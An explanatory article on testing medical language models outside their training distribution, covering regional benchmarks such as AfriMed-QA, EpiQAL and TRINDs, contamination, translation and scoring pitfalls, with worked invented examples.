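# Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Health AI Across Global Regions

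## What out-of-distribution means for a medical language model

A large language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to answer questions. Out-of-distribution evaluation tests such a model on cases that are rare or absent in its training data. In medicine, this largely concerns differences between regions. The best-known tests of medical knowledge come from US licensing examinations, but people also use the models in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs, those below the World Bank's high-income threshold). The common diseases, languages, available drugs and patient record formats there may all differ from those that dominate the training text. Researchers have tried to measure how much these differences matter with examination questions, invented patients, translated tests, hospital records, images, speech and trials in clinics.

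### How a medical test set works

A medical test set consists of cases, reference answers and a scoring rule. A case is a question or a short description of a patient, and its reference answer is the one the test treats as correct. The usual example is MedQA, which draws on the US Medical Licensing Examination. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that MedQA has 10,178 questions for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. Each test question has four options, one of them correct, and the score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly.

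Current models do very well on the test questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on them in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus each scored 94.7%, compared with 87% for human experts and a pass mark of 60%. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public leaderboard, no longer adds models because scores have saturated. Its top three entries, led by OpenAI's o1 at 96.52%, are within 0.2 points of one another.

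Questions without answer options need a different scoring rule, usually a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written for one case. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,756 cases that verified physicians had answered in online medical communities, and used a language model to turn each physician's advice into a rubric. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total of the positive weights, with a floor of zero. For example, a hypothetical rubric might award 10 points for sending the patient to hospital and 5 for asking about pregnancy, and deduct 8 for recommending a useless antibiotic. An answer that sends the patient to hospital and recommends the antibiotic but doesn't ask about pregnancy scores (10 − 8)/15, or 13%. The best of 38 models, GPT-5.2, averaged 39.2% on the real rubrics. That score and the 94.7% on MedQA are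 on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't measure anything about patients.

A MedQA score estimates how often a model would pick the right option on further questions of the same kind, meaning complete, typed, in English, and written for doctors who will practise in the United States. A nurse in a Kenyan health centre may instead ask about a feverish child, partly in Swahili, with no laboratory results to report. A patient in Bangladesh may ask in Bengali about a drug sold under a local name. Neither of them supplies four options, and this difference alone can greatly reduce accuracy. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options on three sets of examination questions, without changing the medicine or the language, mean accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. A model with a high score on the US examination could therefore perform well or poorly in Kenya or Bangladesh.

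### Five sources of distribution shift

In statistics, a distribution is a population of cases and how often each kind occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lists location, demographics and label balance (how common each outcome is) as mismatches that researchers often observe. For a medical language model, it helps to separate five sources of shift: which diseases are common, how they present, what care is available and recommended, which language people use, and whether the input is text, image or speech.

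**Which diseases are common.** The same signs can point to different diseases in different places simply because one disease is more common there. This is a prevalence shift, and its effect can be calculated. The odds of a disease are the probability that a patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not. The odds after seeing the findings (posterior odds) equal the odds before seeing them (prior odds) times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the findings occur in patients with the disease than in patients without it.

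The numbers in this example are invented. Patients with fever come to two clinics, one in a malarial district and the other in a city with no local transmission. At both clinics, a certain set of findings occurs in 60% of patients with malaria and 20% of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Invented example | Malarial district | City without local transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Such patients who have malaria | 30% | 0.1% |
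| Prior odds | 0.30/0.70 = 0.429 | 0.001/0.999 = 0.001 |
| Posterior odds (prior odds × 3) | 1.286 | 0.003 |
| Probability of malaria, given the findings | 56% | 0.3% |

Malaria is the correct diagnosis for more than half of these patients in the district, but for only about 3 in 1,000 in the city. If a test case leaves out where the patient lives, no single diagnosis suits both clinics, and a model that has learned the disease frequencies of one place will tend to misdiagnose patients in the other.

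**How diseases present.** The calculation used a likelihood ratio of 3 for both clinics, but the ratio often differs between clinics. Patients may arrive later in the illness, after taking medicines bought at a market stall, or with a second infection. A rash that textbooks show as red on light skin looks different on dark skin. If the findings in the example became as common among patients without malaria as among those with it, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1 and the findings would provide no information about whether a patient has malaria.

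**What care is available and recommended.** The right advice for the same patient can change with the care that is available and recommended locally. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage (sorting patients by urgency) in Nigerian primary care, gives an example. A model may recognise every emergency and still refer so many mild cases that the hospitals receiving them could not cope. That model would get a perfect safety score if the test counted only missed emergencies.

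Medical questions can be out of distribution because of the language they are written in. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) put the same 1,089 examination questions in several languages to four models that return a probability for each option without writing any text. Jev 1.14 scored 20.1 percentage points lower in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and its neighbours, than in English. Clef-flash scored 39.4 points lower, falling from 93% to 54%.

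An input can be out of distribution because it is an image or speech rather than text. A health worker may photograph a wound or send a voice message, and a model that answers typed questions well may not handle either well. Yang and colleagues measured performance on text and images as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Their best model scored 0.99 on MedQA but only 0.54 at detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, on CT scans. The tasks differ as well as the inputs, so the gap cannot be attributed to the images alone.

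In a real clinic, several of these differences occur together. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) offers a way to divide up the resulting drop in performance. Its introductory example is a model that predicts whether people have a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia and was right 70% of the time there, but 61% of the time in Maryland. The method identifies the kinds of case that are common in both places and uses them to compare the two.

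In an invented example, a model's error rate rises from 10% at home to 25% in a new place. On the kinds of case that occur in both places, the model errs 14% of the time at home, so 4 of the 15 points come from the new place having more difficult but familiar cases. On those same kinds of case in the new place, it errs 20% of the time, and the extra 6 points come from a changed link between findings and outcome. The last 5 points come from cases that were rare or absent in training. Malaria in the two clinics belongs mainly to the 6-point part, since identical findings lead to a different diagnosis.

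The division is useful because the two parts need different fixes. Giving some training cases more weight may address the 4 points, while the 6 points may require newly labelled data from the new location. But the calculation requires a sample of the training cases, which outside researchers rarely have for a commercial language model.

### Three uses of the term

Developers rarely publish the data they used to train their models, and Yan and colleagues call the training corpora "often opaque". Researchers therefore usually have to infer whether a given case is out of distribution, and they have used that term for inferences based on quite different grounds.

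One use of the term refers to the diseases of underrepresented regions. Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, wrote that such diseases "may present out-of-distribution cases", since they occur mostly in the global south, which training data may underrepresent. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has measured it, and diseases that are rare in American hospitals can still be widely written about. Wei, Min and colleagues (2026), in *EpiQAL*, gathered about 10,600 open-access articles from a single journal of neglected tropical diseases. The larger gap in training text may be material from the places where these diseases occur, such as national guidelines, clinic notes, patients' own descriptions, or African examination questions like those in AfriMed-QA.

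In a second use, "out-of-distribution" refers to material published after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. It is much safer to infer that the model has not seen cases written after that date. The main reason to use them is to avoid contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. A model can score well on a contaminated test by recalling answers, and MedQA is at risk because it has been public for years.

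*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) built questions from medical case reports published at different times. GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on reports from the period its training covered and nearly 10 points lower on reports published after its cutoff. The gap could come from contamination, which would raise scores on the older reports, or from outdated knowledge, which would lower scores on the newer ones. Yan and colleagues found a decline after the cutoff in 84% of the 38 models they tested and took it as a sign of contamination. But they also report that much of the loss disappeared once the models could look up medical sources, which fits missing knowledge better than memorised cases.

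Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorisation more directly. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the hidden question. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%. These rates don't prove contamination, because a distinctive set of options may let a model infer a question it never saw. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that contamination can't be measured directly without the training data. Across twelve models, accuracy was 7.4 points higher on the questions a model could reconstruct, but most correct answers were to questions it could not. Familiarity therefore probably raises examination scores somewhat but doesn't account for most of them. It does complicate regional comparisons, because a model may have seen more of an old American test than of a newly written Kenyan one.

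The term also covers questions that a model should decline to answer. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the names of drugs approved in 2025, after the 13 models it studied had been trained. GPT-4 inserted the names into passages of patient information in 15 languages. Each model was instructed to refuse if it did not know the drug, and a GPT-4 model grader (a language model that scores another model's answers) counted the refusals. In the four lower-resource languages, Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali, the refusal rate (higher is better) ranged from 17.6% for the weakest model to 95.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

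A separate honesty test in the same study measured how often models expressed uncertainty instead of giving a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini did so in 90.7% of cases in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, but in 24.5% in the four lower-resource languages. A model that usually expresses uncertainty in some languages can evidently fail to do so in others.

A model that refused every question would score 100% on the drug test, so Ghosh and colleagues also counted refusals of harmless questions. GPT-4o-mini refused at most 0.2% of those in any group of languages. Refusal is also not always right for a newly approved drug, because the drug has usually appeared in published trials under the same name for years. The prompt also invited models to refuse, which a worried patient will not do.

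Two studies can both report "out-of-distribution performance" and reward opposite behaviour. A model that declines to discuss a child with suspected sleeping sickness does well if the test rewards caution and fails if the test requires a diagnosis.

### Why a lower score does not prove a shift

A lower score on a regional test may reflect the test's format as well as the shift. *Benchmarking LLMs for global health* (Asiedu, 2025) describes a shift in performance because Gemini 1.5 scored lower on invented patients with tropical diseases than on tests based on the US examination. But the tropical cases asked for a diagnosis in the model's own words, while the standard American tests offer options. Given how much accuracy fell when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options, format could account for a large part of such a difference, and perhaps all of it.

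Test design can change scores by as much as any plausible effect of region. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) restructured exam questions to make guessing and other shortcuts harder. The best-performing model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points on the English versions and 31 on the Polish ones. Someone who compared its score on an ordinary English test with its score on the harder Polish test might blame the wide gap on Polish, even though most of the loss also appears in English.

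The reference answers may also be wrong. If one in ten is, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. Translation can add errors, because a mistranslated question may no longer match its answer. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of 1,000 examples in each of nine languages, two bilingual experts revised every translation, and the revisions raised some measured scores and lowered others. Part of a model's apparent weakness in a language can therefore come from errors in the test. One easy check is to look for questions on which most models give the same "wrong" answer, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did with the 107 questions that all twelve models missed. Such agreement may reveal a faulty reference answer, though a misconception shared by the models would produce the same pattern.

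A distribution shift does not always make a model perform worse. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of methods for detecting shifts, observes that distributions change constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. Showing that Kenyan patients differ from the patients in the training text therefore does not show that a model performs worse for them.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift in many disciplines, shows how to separate the effect of a shift from the difficulty of the test data. In one example, a model learns to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and then does worse on North American ones. American wheat may look different, or it may grow more densely in the test fields and be harder for any model to pick out, including one trained there. Keeping the test photographs fixed and changing the training data can distinguish these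 explanations. A model trained on images from both continents scored 63.3% on the test fields, while one trained without the test region scored 49.6%. Harder fields cannot explain the 13.7-point gap, because both models were tested on the same photographs.

An outside evaluator cannot retrain GPT-5.6 Luna on Kenyan records to make the equivalent comparison, but can keep the model fixed and compare cases that differ in only one respect. For example, the evaluator can ask the same question in English and in Swahili, with a clinician checking both versions, or present the same complaint as text and as a recording. Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues changed their invented patients' location to San Francisco and kept the symptoms the same. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about prediction models already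 in use. Detecting a change in the incoming data does not show how it affects the model, so the tester has to reproduce the change on a controlled baseline with known correct answers.

Those reference answers need checking again after every change. If the feverish patient in the invented example lives in the city instead of the malarial district, the probability of malaria falls from 56% to 0.3%. A model that then stops diagnosing malaria has responded correctly, but it would be marked wrong against the original reference answer.

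## Examination and research-literature questions from underrepresented regions

Researchers can test a model on another region's medicine by giving it that region's own examination questions. Software can score the answers in the same way as MedQA answers, so researchers can compare the two sets of results. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) presents the first large collection of such questions for Africa.

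### Building AfriMed-QA

The collection has 15,275 questions in English from 621 contributors in 16 countries and over 60 medical schools. The questions cover 32 specialties. Nearly half come from Nigeria, and 369 come from outside Africa (the Philippines, the United States and Australia). The collection includes 4,039 multiple-choice questions, 1,236 short-answer questions, and 10,000 questions that a member of the public might ask a doctor. Professors at medical schools in five countries supplied 3,910 of the multiple-choice questions, and most published scores refer to this expert set.

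Contributors had to use African sources and leave out preparation material for the American examination. A team of clinicians reviewed their work, and only contributors with at least 80% positive ratings could add to the collection. No one could submit more than 300 questions.

Each contributor from the public read an invented scenario, such as a roommate with stomach pain who suspects an ulcer, and wrote a question to ask a local doctor about it. The questions are therefore less natural than they sound. According to Google's account of the project, *AfriMed-QA* (Asiedu, 2025), the scenarios kept people from disclosing their own health problems and from all asking the same things. Tech Square ATL's *When Western-Trained AI Meets African Healthcare* describes plans to add African languages, images and speech.

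Much of the expert set is general medicine. One sample question describes a 29-year-old woman with HIV, weak muscles and a high level of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. It could appear unchanged in an American examination. Another requires naming the disease that *Trypanosoma brucei* causes and tsetse flies transmit. The answer, sleeping sickness, is an African disease, but textbooks everywhere cover it. Only 184 of the 3,910 expert questions (about 5%) are about infectious diseases. A score on the whole set therefore mostly measures knowledge of medicine as African schools teach it, which overlaps heavily with what American schools teach.

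### The 2024 results

Olatunji and colleagues tested 30 models, and newer ones have since replaced them all. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, scoring 79.3% on the expert questions, 8.9 points below its 88.1% on MedQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.7%, 5.6 points below its MedQA score.

GPT-4o's gap between the American and African questions was unusually large. Across the 29 models with both scores, the average gap was about 2 points, and eight models did better on the African questions. The strongest models tended to have the widest gaps. This may be because they had learned more from American exam material, including MedQA itself, or because faulty African questions lowered the scores of models that would otherwise have got them right.

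Faulty questions are common enough in examination sets that the second explanation should be taken seriously. For *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, physicians reviewed samples from four widely used sets and found questions that relied on a missing photograph or heart tracing, and one in India's MedMCQA that asked when "blockers" are indicated without saying which kind. AfriMed-QA's sample question about the woman with HIV is also flawed, because its reference answer is polymyositis, which is a type of myopathy, and "myopathy" is another option.

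The number of answer options matters less. MedQA questions have four, while about nine in ten of the AfriMed-QA questions that Olatunji and colleagues tallied have five, which makes a lucky guess less likely. If GPT-4o guessed at random on every question it could not solve, the extra option would lower its score by less than one point.

GPT-4o's accuracy also varied by country: 87% on questions from Kenya, 85% from Malawi, 82% from Ghana, 73% from Nigeria and 70% from South Africa. These figures are poor evidence about the countries themselves, partly because some samples are small and narrow. South Africa's score comes from only 54 expert questions, all in paediatrics, and has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the mix of specialties explains much of the variation, since models did worse in paediatrics, pathology, surgery, infectious diseases,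 and obstetrics and gynaecology than in fields such as kidney or hormone disease. The mix can't explain all of it, because obstetrics and gynaecology makes up 36% of Kenya's questions and 21% of Nigeria's, yet models did better on Kenya's. Comparing countries within a single specialty would show how much the mix matters.

The specialties where models perform worse are a greater concern, because children's illnesses, childbirth and infections make up so much of the medical work in LMICs. But the questions in one specialty may be harder than those in another for anyone, including a local doctor.

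Models with extra medical training generally did worse than general models of similar size. OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3, scored 66.6%, compared with 73.8% for Llama 3 70B. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the open medical models were small, or that their extra training had fitted them too closely to particular material. Answer formatting may also explain part of the gap, because a correct answer gets no credit if the scoring software can't extract it. With one of the prompts, the software failed 153 times to extract an answer from OpenBioLLM 70B, but only 8 times from Llama 3 70B.

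### Why questions naming African places looked easier

Olatunji and colleagues found that models scored higher on questions that mention an African city or country, the opposite of what would be expected if African content made questions harder. They called the result counter-intuitive and asked for further investigation. They also noted that trainees had written most of the questions with place names, while professors had written the expert set. Authorship and regional content are therefore confounded, and either could explain a difference in scores between the two groups of questions.

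This can mislead badly. Suppose, for example, that trainees write easier questions than professors and that naming an African place makes any question 5 points harder.

| Invented example | Questions naming an African place | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share written by trainees | 80% | 10% |
| Accuracy on trainees' questions | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy on professors' questions | 65% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 81% | 72% |

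The questions with place names look 9 points easier overall, even though the place name made every one of them harder. Comparing trainees' questions only with other trainees' questions would avoid this error, but the comparison would probably be imprecise because the crowdsourced part of AfriMed-QA has only 129 multiple-choice questions.

A place name can also help a model answer an exam question. Olatunji and colleagues give the example of a patient who has recently travelled to Uganda. That detail is usually a hint in an exam, and a model that has seen many such questions may immediately answer malaria. The country gives no such hint when a Ugandan patient visits a clinic in Uganda.

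### Scoring written answers

Multiple-choice scoring does not work for the short-answer questions or those from the public. Olatunji and colleagues first tried three automatic measures that compare a model's text with a reference answer. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, ROUGE-Lsum measures shared sequences of words, and QuestEval generates questions from one text and checks whether the other answers them. None reliably identified correct and complete answers.

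Similarity scores for short answers could be very misleading. Llama 3 70B had nearly the lowest BERTScore, 0.79, and the lowest ROUGE-Lsum, 0.009, despite scoring 74% on the expert questions. The much smaller JSL MedLlama 8B had the highest score on both measures but only 57% on the expert questions. Similarity is a poor guide to medical correctness in any case, because "give the second dose" and "do not give the second dose" share nearly all their words.

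In the human evaluation that followed, 58 clinicians and 321 non-clinicians gave 37,435 ratings on a five-point scale, without knowing whether a model or a person had written each answer. On multiple-choice questions, clinicians gave GPT-4o's answers an average of 4.72 for correctness and human answers 4.63. They flagged possible harm in 1.2% of their ratings of GPT-4o's answers and 2.7% of their ratings of human answers.

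These ratings seem too generous to separate good models from bad ones. Clinicians gave Mistral 7B and GPT-4 the same average score for correctness, 4.60, although Mistral 7B, a small model, got only about half the expert questions right and GPT-4 got 76%. On the short written answers, Mistral 7B had the highest average, ahead of GPT-4o and the human authors. The raters may have rewarded fluent explanations, or the questions they saw may have been easier than the expert set. Either way, GPT-4o's small lead over humans is weak evidence of greater medical skill.

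The non-clinicians rated answers to the public's questions only for relevance, helpfulness and fit with the local context. They preferred the models' answers to clinicians' answers, which were often brief. GPT-4o had the highest average score for local context, at only 1.94 out of 5, but scored 4.24 for helpfulness. People can therefore find an answer helpful even when they see little local context in it. The low local-context scores don't necessarily mean the advice was wrong, since some questions, such as what to eat with an ulcer, may need little local knowledge.

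### Scores since 2024

Newer models score higher, but some of the most prominent figures come from a very small test. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which introduced a family of open medical models, used only 25 AfriMed-QA questions, so each question is worth 4 percentage points. The AfriMed-QA scores in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) are again all multiples of 4, which is consistent with the same 25 questions.

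| Model | AfriMed-QA | MedQA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 88.1% | Olatunji and colleagues, 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 86.5% | *MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92% | 90.1% | *MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025 |
| o3 | 84% | 93.3% | *MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 92.6% | *MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 94.3% | *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026 |
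| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 95.1% | *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the highest MedQA score in the table and the lowest AfriMed-QA score, but it trails Gemini 3 Flash by only three correct answers out of 25 on AfriMed-QA. With 25 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 84% runs from about 65% to 94%, which is too wide to rank these models or tell whether the regional gap has closed.

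Scores on this test are unstable. MedGemma 27B scored 84% in the 2025 report and 72% in the 2026 report. The earlier figure used test-time scaling (extra computation while answering), and Google changed its prompts between the two reports. The general Gemma 3 27B scored 72% in 2025, so the medical model beats it using the 2025 figure but only equals it using the 2026 one.

The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) gives a better idea of progress because it uses a larger test. It reports AfriMed-QA scores for ten models, ranging from 67.2% to 85.7%, and a score such as 85.57% cannot come from a test of only 25 questions. The best score is about 6 points above GPT-4o's in 2024, though the two studies may not have used the same questions.

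Later scores also carry a risk of contamination that the 2024 scores did not. Olatunji and colleagues could argue that the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o was real because the questions were new. The collection has since become public, and Google used 1,003 of its questions to train MedGemma. Those were separate from the test questions, but training on them still exposes a model to the same kind of examination.

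### EpiQAL: questions from research papers

Research papers provide new material on diseases that examinations barely cover. Wei and colleagues used papers on neglected tropical diseases to build EpiQAL, a multiple-choice test in which the model is given the paper before answering. A model with no prior knowledge of Marburg virus can still do well if it interprets the paper correctly, so EpiQAL mainly tests the use of unfamiliar evidence, while AfriMed-QA tests prior knowledge.

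Alibaba's Qwen3-30B wrote the questions and options from 500 papers. Three other models then judged each option three times, giving nine votes. An option stayed if it had at least six votes in its favour, went to a human reviewer if it had exactly five, and was otherwise out. This settled over 96% of options without human help. The finished test has three parts:

- 475 questions ask for a fact stated in the paper.
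- 478 questions require an inference from several findings, such as what best distinguishes dogs that survive rabies from those that die.
- 479 questions ask for the paper's conclusion, with its Discussion section removed.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking scored 92.8% on facts, 81.8% on inferences and 72.0% on conclusions. GPT-5-mini scored 90.5%, 53.3% and 59.9%, respectively. Mistral 7B had the best score on conclusions, 80.8%, although the same small model family answered only half of AfriMed-QA's expert questions correctly.

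This odd result has a lot to do with the scoring. According to the models' instructions, several options, or none, may be correct, but each inference and conclusion question has exactly one right answer. A model that picks the right option and one more gets no credit. GPT-4o-mini scored 22% on inferences under this rule and 65% under a measure that gives partial credit. Mistral 7B rarely picked extra options.

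GPT-5-mini scored 50.2% on inference questions with the paper and 47.7% without it, so some of these questions may not require the paper. On factual questions, its score fell from 90.5% to 1.5% without the paper. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not separate epidemiological reasoning from general scientific reading.

To check for memorisation, they built a second test from 96 papers published in March 2026, after the release of all but one of the 14 models they tried. The order of the models barely changed. The Spearman rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.94 for facts, 0.95 for inferences and 0.96 for conclusions. With no ties, this correlation is

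ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1.

The formula uses only ranks, so it cannot detect a change that affects every model equally. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on old papers and 60%, 50% and 40% on new ones, every d is zero and the correlation is 1, even though each model has lost 30 points. A high correlation helps someone choose between models, but it does not show whether the chosen model is accurate enough for a health ministry to use.

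In another experiment, Wei and colleagues had a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write questions from 50 papers for each part of EpiQAL. The tested models ranked in largely the same order, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.86. But average scores rose from 77% to 88% on facts, and fell from 52% to 40% on inferences and from 49% to 37% on conclusions. An EpiQAL score therefore depends heavily on which model wrote the questions.

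Average scores are a better guide to memorisation than rankings. In all three parts, the averages on the March 2026 papers were within about 2 points of those on the original papers, which is reassuring for the models as a group. Individual scores moved more, with GPT-4o-mini rising from 22% to 34% on inferences. But each part had at most 96 questions, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about 10 points, so a single model's change is hard to interpret. The new papers also came from the same journal and went through the same process, so they tested a change of date but not of region.

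Wei and colleagues also applied their method to 82 papers from a general epidemiology journal, which comes closer to testing the effect of subject matter. The 14 models' unweighted average accuracy on inferences was 66%, compared with 53% for the tropical disease papers. Their averages for facts and conclusions were only 3 or 4 points higher than for the tropical disease papers. Tropical diseases may be harder for models to reason about, or the general journal's papers may have led to easier questions.

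### What examination questions can test

Examination questions are good at testing recall and the ability to reason from a complete set of facts, both of which matter. A model that cannot state the correct treatment for severe malaria will not be safe in a district where malaria is common, and a few hundred well-checked questions can be enough to reveal such a gap.

These questions are much weaker at testing whether a model knows when it lacks information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 245 AfriMed-QA questions and told five models that they could decline to answer. GPT-5.4 still picked a wrong option 68% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 82%. The rates on altered MedQA questions were almost the same, 64% and 81%, so this failure to abstain does not seem to be regional. A stricter instruction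 to abstain when unsure cut the AfriMed-QA rates to 47% and 66%.

The same study found similar behaviour in ordinary conversations, which are less artificial than a question with a missing option. It included 181 questions that needed more context and had no obvious danger signs, taken from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics by physicians. GPT-5.4 answered 73% of these without asking for clarification, and DeepSeek R1 answered 96%. An ordinary examination cannot reveal this behaviour because the question writer has already gathered the information.

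Simulated consultations can test some of this. In AgentClinic, which Google used to evaluate MedGemma, a model has to question a patient and order tests before making a diagnosis. Google's version included 215 cases derived from MedQA, with GPT-4o playing the patient. Researchers could convert African examination questions in the same way, although a simulated patient may be more forthcoming than a real one.

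The question about the woman with HIV and weak muscles supplies a creatine kinase result, which many health centres could not obtain. Without it, a health worker would have to decide whether her weakness justified a long journey to a hospital. A question writer can state that there is no laboratory and ask for the best next step, but that gives the model information about the clinic that it would have to find out in practice.

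The question also ends with the diagnosis. Her care would continue for months, and she might miss doses, react badly to a drug or fail to improve because the diagnosis was wrong. A test that ends after one answer cannot show whether a model would detect these problems and change its advice.

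## Invented patients with one detail changed at a time

Researchers who write their own test cases can measure how much each fact given to the model matters by removing or changing it and leaving the rest of the case alone. Asiedu and colleagues did this with TRINDs (short for tropical and infectious diseases), which turns 52 short written descriptions of patients into 11,719 test queries.

### From 52 patients to 11,719 queries

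TRINDs grew out of research on bias. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) presents seven sets of questions meant to bring out biased answers from medical models such as Google's Med-PaLM 2. One set, with 106 questions, covers tropical diseases. Its writers used sources such as the World Health Organization to list each disease's symptoms, the places where it is common and the habits that put people there at risk. They combined these facts into 52 invented patients. Raters judged whether the models' answers were biased, but not whether the diagnoses were right.

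Asiedu and colleagues took 52 of the questions, covering 50 diseases, and asked models for a diagnosis instead. These seed cases are the hand-written vignettes from which a model later generated variants. One describes a man in Angola's Uige province, and its reference answer is sleeping sickness.

| Part of the case | The patient from Uige |
|---|---|
| General symptoms | Fever, severe headaches, irritability, fatigue, aching muscles and joints |
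| Specific symptoms | Skin rash, confusion, unusual sleeping during the day |
| Personal attributes | 28 years old, male |
| Location | Lives in Uige province |
| Risk factor | Owns domestic animals |

Asiedu and colleagues made nine shorter versions of each seed case by leaving out different parts. One version of the man's case keeps only his symptoms, and another drops only his rash, confusion and daytime sleeping. They also wrote counterfactual cases, which are copies with one detail changed. In these, the patient lives in San Francisco, is a woman, or has a stated race.

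| Set | Queries |
|---|---|
| Seed cases | 52 |
| Parts left out | 468 |
| Location changed to San Francisco | 52 |
| Race stated (Asian, Black or White) | 159 |
| Gender changed (male, female or non-binary) | 159 |
| French translation | 52 |
| Multiple-choice versions | 153 |
| Seed cases retold in the first person | 52 |
| New patients with the same disease, in clinical and first-person wording | 5,270 |
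| New patients with different symptoms and wording, in clinical and first-person wording | 5,302 |

A language model wrote the last two sets, which make up 90% of the total. For each of these sets, it invented about 50 new patients per seed case and described every patient in both wordings. For example, the man from Uige became an 18-year-old woman in Idjwi with the same symptoms.

Asiedu and colleagues told the model to choose places where the disease is common, and they used a model to filter out bad variants. But the filter checked only whether the symptoms matched the disease and whether such a patient could exist, not whether another disease was more likely.

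In one published variant of the Uige case, a man in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, has had fever and severe headaches for three months, with confusion and a slightly stiff neck. South Africa has no known local transmission of human sleeping sickness, and KwaZulu-Natal has one of the world's highest HIV rates. A doctor there would probably suspect tuberculous or fungal meningitis, but the reference answer is still sleeping sickness.

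### Results for Gemini Ultra

The paper tested two Google models, Gemini Ultra and the health-specialised MedLM Medium. (In Google's later account of the project, Asiedu says the model was Gemini 1.5.) Each model answered every query five times and had to name a single diagnosis without being given options. Another model graded the answers and accepted those that meant the same as the correct diagnosis, such as "tapeworm" for taeniasis.

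| Version of the seed cases | Gemini Ultra | MedLM Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Full case | 61.5% | 47.9% |
| Full case in the first person | 68.7% | 46.0% |
| Full case in French | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Symptoms alone | 46.8% | – |
| Symptoms, age and gender | 44.9% | – |
| Everything except the specific symptoms | 44.5% | – |

Gemini Ultra did best when the cases gave symptoms, location and risk factors but not age or gender. Asiedu and colleagues conclude that models need context as well as symptoms. That seems right, but the way they built the cases made this result very likely. They chose each location because the disease is common there, and each risk factor because it is linked to the disease, so both nearly always point to the reference answer. Real patients also have details that point to the wrong diagnosis.

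Every patient in TRINDs has a tropical or infectious disease, and the prompt describes the model as an expert in such diseases. A model would lose no points for diagnosing sleeping sickness in every tired person from Uige. The scores therefore measure how often a model recognises these diseases, but not how often it wrongly diagnoses them in people who have something else.

The drop from 61.5% to 46.8% is about eight of the 52 cases. Whether that is more than chance depends on how many answers changed in each direction when the context was removed, which can't be worked out from the percentages. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split as uneven as eight right answers becoming wrong and no wrong answers becoming right would happen less than 1% of the time. If 14 answers became wrong and six became right, the net loss would still be eight, but a split at least that uneven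 would happen about 12% of the time. Experiments of this kind should publish both counts.

Gemini Ultra's accuracy fell about as much when the cases were translated into French as when all the context was removed, while MedLM's fell by only 2 points. A single researcher translated the cases, so some of Gemini's drop could come from the wording of the translation. The French set also pairs languages and places somewhat arbitrarily. Angola's official language is Portuguese, for example, so a patient in Uige is unlikely to describe his symptoms in French.

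Stating a patient's race or changing the gender made no statistically significant difference to the diagnosis. The test included only 52 patients, too few to rule out a modest effect. It also covered only diagnosis, and a model could name the right disease for everyone while giving some patients worse advice.

Retelling the cases in the first person did not lower Gemini Ultra's accuracy either. Asiedu and colleagues also found no significant difference between clinical and first-person wording in the much larger model-written sets. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), however, reports that clinical models lose accuracy when patients describe their illness in their own words.

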